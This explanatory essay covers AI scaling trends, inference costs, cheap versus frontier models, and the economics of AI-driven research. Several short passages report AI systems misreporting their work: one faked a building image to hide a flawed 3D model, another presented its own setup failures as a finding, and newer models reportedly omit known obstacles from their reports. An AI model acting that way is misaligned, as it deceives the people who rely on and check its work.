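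The faster pace may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can often check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It used WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. That measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

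METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure of progress that is closer to work. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half of the time. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is almost sevenfold growth a year.

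That number depends partly on which tasks METR uses. With its earlier, smaller set of tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days, or about 4.6-fold growth a year. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, although the models were the same.

METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late or skip them. It regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models reached that range in spring 2026. The horizon data are therefore good evidence of very fast growth up to that point, but little evidence of whether it has continued.

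Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, neared the maximum even faster. The best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems when the set appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because between them Epoch AI corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can't explain a rise of that size.

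AI can easily seem to have stopped improving when models reach the ceiling of a test. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, concluded from a curve of MMLU-Pro scores that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only a point or two. But any percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100, whatever the model can do on other tasks, and Shukla anchored the curve to only two models. Similarly, the end of FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't show whether the next model will be better at mathematics.

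### Ord's case that the gains depend on costly inference

None of these trends shows how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from running them for longer. This matters because a developer pays for training once, while every request adds an inference cost.

In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's improvement came from using more tokens per answer. His paper, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude model that he assumed it was built from. The newer model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when he compared answers of the same length. The other 28 points came from letting the model use up to 30 times as many tokens.

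By this method, longer reasoning accounted for 82 per cent of the gain on that test, 63 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on a practice version of a mathematics competition. Ord had data for only one pair of models, so these shares may not hold for other pairs.

Ord's next essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning scales badly. He read the slopes off charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

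Developers could afford such increases at first because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. If it makes up 1 per cent of a training budget, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9 per cent to the total. Once it makes up half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the cheap gains ended. After that, he thought, inference would be the main way to get better results from more computing.

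In a third essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, roughly what a human software engineer costs. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR only estimated them.

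Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, and that someone has to pay for those answers each time. But it argues that the burden does not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

In an example Epoch AI gives from the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since distilled models tend to do especially well on them.

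On reinforcement learning, Epoch AI objects that Ord had few data points and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its original charts. The slope also depends on the algorithm, and a better method more than doubled it in one experiment at a much smaller scale. OpenAI had little reason to make the process efficient while it was still a small part of the budget. The 10,000-fold figure therefore roughly describes two early models and is a poor basis for predicting later ones.

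Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that AI can cost more simply because it is doing larger tasks, just as a person charges more for eight hours of work than for one. Progress would be unsustainable if the cost of AI rose as a share of what a human would charge for the same task. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, but it illustrates the argument with made-up data. Ord's hourly figures come close to measuring this share and suggest that costs did rise faster than task length, though they cover few models and rely on doubtful prices.

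Later evidence suggests that models have also become better at solving problems without long reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports a test of Astra on 37 sets of tasks without the usual written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of them, whereas the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four. This counts against Ord's worry that developers may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but it doesn't show how much Astra's extra ability cost to create.

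Ord's argument is strongest for a new capability on the day it appears. The first users may pay so much that a human would be cheaper, and a chart of what AI can do will then include tasks that businesses can't afford to use it for. Epoch AI's reply is stronger for the same capability a year or two later. If the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, GPT-5's $120 an hour would drop to between $12 and $24 after one year. In that case, high inference costs would delay the benefits of a new model but not prevent them.

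### Which returns diminish

Returns per unit of compute diminish. The scaling law shows this most sharply, but the ECI shows it too. Each year, developers have needed about five times as much compute as the year before to gain the same 14 points on the index. Compute alone would have gained less, since better algorithms produced part of the improvement.

Returns per dollar diminish more slowly than returns per unit of computation, because a dollar buys more computation each year, but they still fall quickly. Suppose a developer gained 14 points with a $100 million training run. If each further 14 points required 3.5 times as much spending, the next 14 would take a $350 million run and the following 14 a run of more than $1.2 billion.

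Returns per year have not diminished so far, but they have depended on spending that grows much faster than the economy. The cost of one training run would rise from $500 million in 2026 to about $75 billion in 2030 if it grew 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks the trends can continue until then, but they can't continue indefinitely.

Progress would probably slow when budgets stopped growing, but it could continue. In *The Race to Efficiency*, Lu (2025) calculates how long it would take to cut loss by about a third under a particularly harsh scaling law. Without efficiency gains, a developer would need about 3,000 times its original computing capacity or training time. With constant power, the same cut would take about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years, or about five years if it doubled every six months.

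The rates above suggest roughly how much progress at the frontier would slow if budgets stopped growing. Chips improving 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improving 2.8-fold would still raise effective compute about 4.2-fold a year, compared with nearly 15-fold when budgets also grow 3.5-fold. If ECI points follow the logarithm of effective compute, a flat budget would cut progress from 14 points a year to 7 or 8. That assumes researchers could keep finding better algorithms without running ever-larger experiments, which may be too optimistic.

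How much more useful a better model is depends on the job. A lower error rate adds almost nothing if the model already writes acceptable letters. But METR's estimates suggest large returns on long software tasks. Time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, grew almost sevenfold a year while training costs grew 3.5-fold. Part of that growth came from better algorithms and higher spending on inference rather than from training spending. A task that takes twice as long also isn't always worth twice as much.

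For some problems, a partial solution is worth nothing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, but says it is unclear whether such cases exist. If they do, a developer could spend heavily on a tiny gain in average accuracy and still get good value.

If a step in capability costs 3.5 times as much as the last one, it has to bring 3.5 times the benefit to be equally good value. That is plausible if the next model can finish work that earlier models could not, but very unlikely if it is only slightly better at work they could already do.

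## For which tasks is a cheap model enough?

Businesses already do much of their AI work with cheaper models and save the expensive ones for harder jobs. Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer at the equipment maker Schneider Electric, told Fortune (2026) that relatively cheap models are quite often good enough for the products his company builds. Other companies use a router, a program that picks a suitable, low-priced model for each request.

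Big Technology, a newsletter, gives the example of Muse, a personal assistant that Meta built on models below the frontier. The newsletter's author had expected the weaker models to make Muse fail, but found that it worked quite well, although it had fewer than a million daily users. Meta's Muse Spark model costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50.

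A simple way to save money is to try the cheap model first and use the expensive one only when it fails. Suppose an attempt costs *c* with the cheap model and *C* with the expensive one, checking an answer costs *v*, and the cheap model succeeds with probability *p*. The average cost is:

*c + v + (1 − p)·C*

This is less than C, the cost of going straight to the expensive model, whenever c + v is less than p·C.

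In results that Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 50 cents each. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside it, solved 85.8 per cent at 13 cents each. Trying Sol first and giving its failures to Astra would cost about 20 cents a puzzle if checking Sol's answers were free, and should solve at least as many puzzles as Astra alone. The saving would disappear if each check cost more than about 30 cents.

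### What buyers spend their money on

Ramp, which handles company cards and bills for US businesses, has some of the best data on which AI models they buy. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, shows that frontier models (Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol) fell from a peak of 53 per cent of the tokens businesses used in August 2026 to 45 per cent in early September. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default.

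Ramp measured this fall in frontier models' share of tokens, but Big Technology reported it as a fall in their share of spending. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), their share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7 per cent to 69.5 per cent in October. If their share of tokens was still about 45 per cent, businesses were paying nearly three times as much per token for frontier models as for other models.

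These figures mostly describe heavy users at technology firms. One per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A law firm or a school might need the best models much less often.

Developers who shop around use cheaper models far more. Tunguz (2026), an investor, found that 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, went to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these achieved about 77 per cent of the frontier's measured performance at 2.5 per cent of the cost of Claude Fable 5. By contrast, the data company YipitData found that the frontier companies dominated AI spending among small businesses. Those companies also sell cheap models, so this finding doesn't show that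 small businesses want the most capable ones.

Even businesses that pay for frontier models don't always want the most expensive one. Kharazian considered Fable 5 the best model on the market when Anthropic released it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending there. Kharazian concluded that the extra performance wasn't worth the price. But the figures cover only one month, and the US government had briefly blocked the model's release.

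Sellers could also be pushing customers towards models they don't need. In May 2026, Kharazian told readers that Anthropic has an incentive to do this because it earns more when customers buy expensive tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Six months later, Anthropic gave customers more restrained advice, recommending Opus 5.5 for most tasks, the smaller Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work and Haiku 5.5 for simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting messages. Mowshowitz agrees in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks.

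### Does cheap AI create demand for better AI?

The usual reply is that people who start with cheap AI soon find harder uses for it, and then pay for better models. Spending up to the middle of 2026 fits this account. According to Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025, despite predictions that it would level off as tokens got cheaper.

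Firms that buy the cheapest models also tend to buy expensive ones. In Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), businesses that used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June 2026, about 23 times as much as a typical business that paid for AI, and 96.4 per cent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Firms that are enthusiastic about AI may buy more of every kind, so this doesn't prove that cheap models led them to buy better ones.

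Growth in spending on tokens has since slowed sharply. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reported that spending barely grew in August and September, even though businesses used more tokens. In October, spending rose 1.65 per cent while the average price per token fell 21 per cent, which implies that use grew by nearly 30 per cent. Businesses were still responding to lower prices by using more AI, but only enough to keep their bills roughly level.

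Even those figures give the reply some support. If the frontier share applies to all the spending, businesses spent about 4 per cent more on frontier models in October and about 4 per cent less on the others. One month can't establish a trend, but it suggests that buyers have not simply been moving to cheaper models.

Kharazian expects the next wave of demand to favour fast, inexpensive models. Between June and October, customer support rose from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent of the spending that Ramp could classify, possibly because companies were setting up chatbots. A chatbot that tells customers where their parcels are would gain little from a model that can prove theorems. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks. They left government and real estate out of their benchmark and chose fields where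 they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance.

### When many cheap attempts can replace a better model

A cheap model that usually fails can still be useful if someone can afford to run it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a correct answer is easy to recognise, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

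*1 − (1 − p)^k*

The table shows how quickly this works for three values of p, assuming 2 cents per attempt, which is about what DeepSeek V4 Flash costs on a typical benchmark task.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 300 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | about 300 | $6 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | about 3,000 | $60 |
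| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.03% | about 3 million | $60,000 |

If a cheap model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, running it many times easily makes up for its lack of capability, and will almost certainly solve the problem for a few dollars. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, a better model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would need only one ten-thousandth as many. If the price of an attempt fell 5- to 13-fold a year, it would take about four to six years to get the same saving from falling prices alone.

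If the true probability of success is zero, extra attempts achieve nothing. A developer who has seen 1,000 failures and no successes can't tell whether the probability is one in 10,000, one in a million or zero, so it is hard to know when to stop paying for more attempts.

Real attempts are also far from independent. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had an open-weight model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 per cent. But if every attempt at every bug had had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts per bug would have fixed 97 per cent.

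The same gap appears with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports one evaluation in which Astra succeeded 88.0 per cent of the time on the first try and 99.2 per cent within four. A weaker model succeeded 55.9 per cent of the time on the first try and 68.7 per cent within four, still below Astra's first-try rate. If the weaker model's attempts had been independent, it would have reached 96 per cent within four.

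The average hides large differences between problems. A model may solve half of the problems almost every time and the other half almost never, so repeated attempts add little. It may also misread a question in the same way on every attempt. Current models seem to be worse than people at learning from earlier failures. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and found little evidence that they improved with experience.

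### The cost of checking

Somebody also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Suppose an expert earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check each answer. Checking 300 answers would cost $3,000, compared with $6 for producing them. Making the model cheaper would hardly change the total, while a better model that needed only three attempts would cut the cost of checking to $30.

When most of a model's answers are wrong, even a small flaw in the check can let through many wrong answers. If a test accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones, and the model is right 1 per cent of the time, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. If the model is right once in a million attempts, the same test will accept about 10,000 wrong answers for every correct one.

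Using another AI as the checker often doesn't solve this. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. When the team used an AI judge instead, GPT-5.5 scored almost three times as high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators must therefore have rejected nearly two thirds of the projects that the AI judge passed.

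The judge struggled for much the same reasons as the AI workers. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it, which current agents do badly.

Making repeated attempts with a cheap model works best when a computer can check the result accurately, as with a proof written in a formal language or a program with thorough tests. It works badly for a business plan, because the company can try only one plan at a time and may not know for years whether it worked.

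Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test gave models 68 unsolved math problems, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each. Astra solved two, and the other models that Epoch AI named solved none. At the full budget, each solution would cost about $10,000, which is cheap if a mathematician would otherwise have spent months on the problem.

A dollar limit should favour cheaper models, since they can do more work before the money runs out. The result therefore suggests that some problems need a more capable model, because a cheaper one wouldn't solve them in any affordable number of attempts. But the evidence is only two successes, and a model with exactly Astra's average chance of success would still have solved none of the 68 problems about 13 per cent of the time.

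### Where even the best models fall short

Even the most expensive models aren't good enough for some ordinary work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test in which it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against a list of what a human employee would have to get right. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of those requirements on average.

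That was far from finishing 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

Some of the mistakes were basic. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but it still designed a graphic with far too much information. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

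In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They may have come closer than their predecessors, but a manager who needs finished work still can't delegate it to them.

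Users had similar complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz wrote that it had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and that it could solve extremely hard problems but had just as much trouble working out what the user wanted. The company Every, whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work, reported that nobody who tested Astra went back to using it. The team found that it stopped too soon on large programming jobs and wrote worse than before. Altman admitted that OpenAI had more to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

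People with hard, well-defined problems liked Astra much more. One user said it had finished a mathematics project that he had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. Kan and colleagues ranked it first on their benchmark of 206 tasks, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz gathered reactions from people who chose to post them, so we can't tell from these how most users felt. Still, the complaints resemble the failures in Epoch AI's tests closely enough to take seriously.

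### Capability, reliability or context?

Missing context would be the easiest problem to fix. A new employee also produces poor work before learning who will read a report and what the boss dislikes. Companies can give models this kind of information without waiting for better models, and some failures at work probably have no deeper cause than missing context. But Fable had context for its graphic, in the form of plenty of examples, and did not pick up what made them good.

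Even when a model can do a task, the time it saves depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand and ten minutes to check, and an employee redoes it by hand whenever the model fails. With a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the employee spends an average of 34 minutes on each job. At 95 per cent, that falls to 13 minutes. But if checking takes 50 minutes, the 95 per cent model saves only 7 minutes per job, and the 60 per cent model adds 14 minutes.

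Better models aren't more reliable in every respect. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a paper that tested AI agents on two benchmarks and found that reliability trailed accuracy by a large margin. On some measures, reliability did not improve at all as models advanced. For example, agents had trouble with small changes in data formats and misjudged their own chances of success. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says its 6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. An employee who can't trust those reports has to spend longer checking the work.

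Good judgement is still a capability, since a model that had it could complete tasks that current models can't. Training a more capable model seems to help with some of this work. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects done to a professional standard rose from 2.5 per cent to 16.1 per cent in under eight months. Fable 5 set the 16.1 per cent record, with about twice the score of Opus 4.8. The older models could not have produced the same result however cheap they became, because the evaluators needed one acceptable piece of work and would have had to sift through the failures themselves to find it.

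The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that a model's judgement doesn't reliably improve with its ability to solve hard problems. A higher score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the next model will be better to work with. For open-ended office work, the case for a new model depends on tests like Epoch AI's, which so far show that models give useful help but a person still has to finish the work.

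### How much existing AI goes unused

Most businesses use very little of the AI they can already buy. In October 2026, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee a month on AI, the top 10 per cent spent $801, and the top 1 per cent spent $10,200. The typical firm was probably paying for little more than chatbot subscriptions. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) had compared a lower median, $11.38, to the cost of one seat on a business plan for ChatGPT or Claude.

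The 600-fold difference in spending between the top 1 per cent of firms and the median is hard to explain entirely by the kind of work they do. But not all of this gap is wasted potential, because the heaviest spenders are largely technology and finance firms backed by venture capital, and a restaurant chain would be unwise to copy their budgets. High spending may also include a lot of waste.

Businesses also still use AI mainly while their staff are at work. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), Ramp found that Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of their company card transactions. Agents working steadily through the week would do about 14 per cent of their work on Sundays. The decline could partly reflect new customers who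 close at weekends, but it gives no sign that businesses have handed large amounts of work to agents that run unattended.

Existing models provide considerable value that company revenues don't capture. Stanford HAI estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI, which is the value people get beyond what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. It had risen 54 per cent in a year through some mixture of better models and wider use, which the estimate doesn't separate. If wider use accounted for half of that growth and kept adding 27 per cent a year, the surplus would reach about $277 billion after another two years, even without new models.

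That is only an illustration, and gains inside businesses are even harder to predict. They can come quickly. Customer support, which cheap models can often handle, became a significant part of spending in Ramp's data within four months. Other work will take longer because firms have to reorganise it, decide who is responsible for mistakes and find out which tasks a model can do well enough.

Testing a model on routine tasks can show which ones are worth automating. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, from its October test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The institute now partly automates that step in its daily work. Any firm could run a similar trial on its own routine jobs, starting with the cheapest model and trying a more expensive one only when it fails.

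## How much would science gain from more capable AI?

Scientific discovery is one of the best reasons to want a more capable model, which might find treatments that cheap models never would. But discoveries also take experiments, data and time, which a smarter AI doesn't automatically supply.

### What limits a very intelligent AI

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task and how soon. He gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots.

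Amodei lists five things that could hold back even an extremely intelligent AI. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time, and scientists often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. The last two limits are the laws of physics and human constraints such as legislation, habits and slow institutions.

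He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually. For example, it might help scientists develop tests on cells in a dish to replace experiments on live animals. He therefore rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

He assumes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Reaching that would take many further steps in capability, so the next model would provide only part of the benefit he forecasts.

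### Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models Amodei's question mathematically. He treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, which include microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

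A bottleneck is a task that limits total output however well or cheaply the other tasks are done. Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter, θ. When θ is 1, good work on one task fully makes up for poor work on another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks matter more. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks and θ is −1. If one improves without limit and the other stays the same, the project's output only doubles.

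Jones and a colleague had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ seemed to be below zero in all of them and was about −1 in the median field. They studied differences between people on research teams, so applying these estimates to machines is an assumption. To support it, Jones says that in his own work a computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

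In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines so as to make the fastest progress it can. Its progress is then:

*growth rate of Z = ζ·Z^(φ−1)·D / [γ·(µ/M)^(θ/(θ−1)) + (1−γ)·(w/H)^(θ/(θ−1))]^((θ−1)/θ)*

Z is whatever the research aims to improve, such as crop yields or the survival of cancer patients. D is the budget, and γ is the share of tasks that machines perform. Machines cost µ per unit and have an average productivity of M, while researchers earn a wage of w and have a productivity of H. ζ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects later progress. When θ is −1, the equation becomes simpler:

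*growth rate of Z = ζ·Z^(φ−1)·D / [γ·√(µ/M) + (1−γ)·√(w/H)]²*

The expression in brackets adds the difficulty of the machine tasks to that of the human tasks, each measured by the cost of doing them. Progress speeds up when either part shrinks, but the other part limits how much.

### Ten times cheaper or ten times better

The cost of machines and their productivity enter this equation only as a ratio, µ/M, so a tenfold fall in price has the same effect as a tenfold rise in productivity. This is an inference from the equation that Jones does not draw himself. If it is right, falling prices can replace improvements in capability on research tasks that AI already does, such as writing code to analyse data.

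Jones's examples also show that either kind of improvement can add only a little on those tasks alone. He assumes that machines and other non-labour costs make up a third of research spending, which roughly matches official figures. With θ at −1, infinitely productive machines would then raise the rate of progress 2.25-fold. The rate rises 1.5-fold because the machine tasks no longer slow the project, and by another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on the human tasks.

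Even that is too optimistic for AI, because a better language model doesn't improve a telescope. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks and the machines doing the other half don't improve, infinitely productive AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

Cheaper AI could deliver most of this gain fairly soon. Under the same assumptions, progress would be 1.27 times as fast if AI's price fell to a tenth of its current level, and 1.38 times as fast if it fell to a hundredth. Prices for performance near the recent frontier have fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, and at that rate AI would reach a hundredth of its current price in two to three years. After that, even a perfect model would add only about 4 per cent to the rate of progress if it did only the same tasks.

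The gains would also be much smaller in a laboratory that spends little on AI. If AI accounted for 2 per cent of the budget, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by only about 4 per cent, unless it took over new tasks.

Lower prices can also widen the range of tasks that AI performs. Jones assumes that a laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine does more work per dollar than a person. If an AI can do a task but costs ten times as much as a researcher, a tenfold fall in price is enough to make it competitive. But if the AI can't do the task at all, only greater capability can add that task to the range.

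Better accuracy can also widen the range of research tasks AI can do. When researchers have to check all of an AI's answers, checking remains a human task and can become a bottleneck. Jones notes that AI able to check its own work reliably could take on more of the research. A model that seems only to improve at an existing task may therefore be worth more than the equation suggests, if people can safely stop checking it.

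### Taking over more of the research

The possible gains grow very quickly once AI takes over tasks that people now do. The table uses Jones's assumptions to show the limits on the rate of progress with infinitely productive AI. Jones treats all machine tasks as infinitely productive, while the right-hand column extends his method to the case where half of them, such as work with microscopes, don't improve.

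| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Limit if all machine tasks improve | Limit if half of them improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |

The figure of 225 depends on removing almost every bottleneck. If laboratory equipment stays as it is, the limit falls to about 18. The last few tasks left to humans also matter far more than the earlier ones, because they hold back everything else.

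Capability and cheapness work best together. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, and he calculates what that would take. If AI performed 60 per cent of human research tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, but if it performed 80 per cent, about 10 times would be enough. Because price and productivity are interchangeable in his equation, a capable but expensive model could bring much of its benefit only after it became cheap.

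Much smaller gains would still be valuable. A 1.44-fold increase would raise productivity growth from 1.8 to about 2.6 per cent a year. Over 150 years, living standards would rise almost 50-fold instead of about 15-fold. But a speed-up in a few sciences would raise overall growth by less, because the economy has its own bottlenecks. Faster progress in software, for example, does little to lower the cost of housing or nursing.

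The model's results depend on the share of tasks that a new AI model would take over, which nobody has measured in most sciences. Jones suggests splitting research projects into small tasks, then testing people and AI on each one. PaperBench, for example, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks, of which the best AI could do 21 per cent when he wrote. That figure is old, and replicating a paper is easier than deciding what to study. A similar test in cancer research or materials science would be a much better guide to the value of the next AI model than another exam score.

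### When ideas get harder to find

Faster progress may not last. Researchers often make the easier discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, and the parameter φ in Jones's equation represents it.

When φ is 1, past progress has no effect on the growth rate. When φ is below 1, growth slows as Z rises unless research increases, and when φ is below zero, even the absolute size of each year's improvement shrinks. Jones cites evidence from Bloom and colleagues (2020) that φ is below 1 for both the whole economy and Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip.

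Suppose φ is zero, and research adds 5 units a year to a battery that stores 100 units. Capacity would grow by 5 per cent in the first year. If a better AI doubles the annual gain to 10 units, capacity grows by 10 per cent instead. Ten years later the battery stores 200 units, compared with 150 without the better AI, but a gain of 10 units is again only 5 per cent.

A single improvement in AI capability, or a single fall in the price of AI, may therefore speed up science for a while before the effect fades. Anyone who treats the speedup as permanent will overestimate the benefit.

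This pattern is also a reason to keep improving capability, because if the remaining problems get harder, cheap models may eventually run out of scientific problems they can solve. No one has shown when that would happen. How much science would gain from more capable models also depends on why ideas are getting harder to find. Jones has argued elsewhere that each scientist can master a shrinking share of what humanity knows. If so, a model with broad knowledge could find connections that specialists miss, and existing models already have very broad knowledge.

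### Mathematics: many proofs, less understanding

Mathematics is close to the best case for AI. Jones expects very intelligent AI to speed up research most where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics. Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an unreleased model had settled a question about the equations engineers use to describe moving fluids. The question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof shows that the speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

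About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost of the computing at $6 million to $10 million, based on what OpenAI charged for its most advanced public model.

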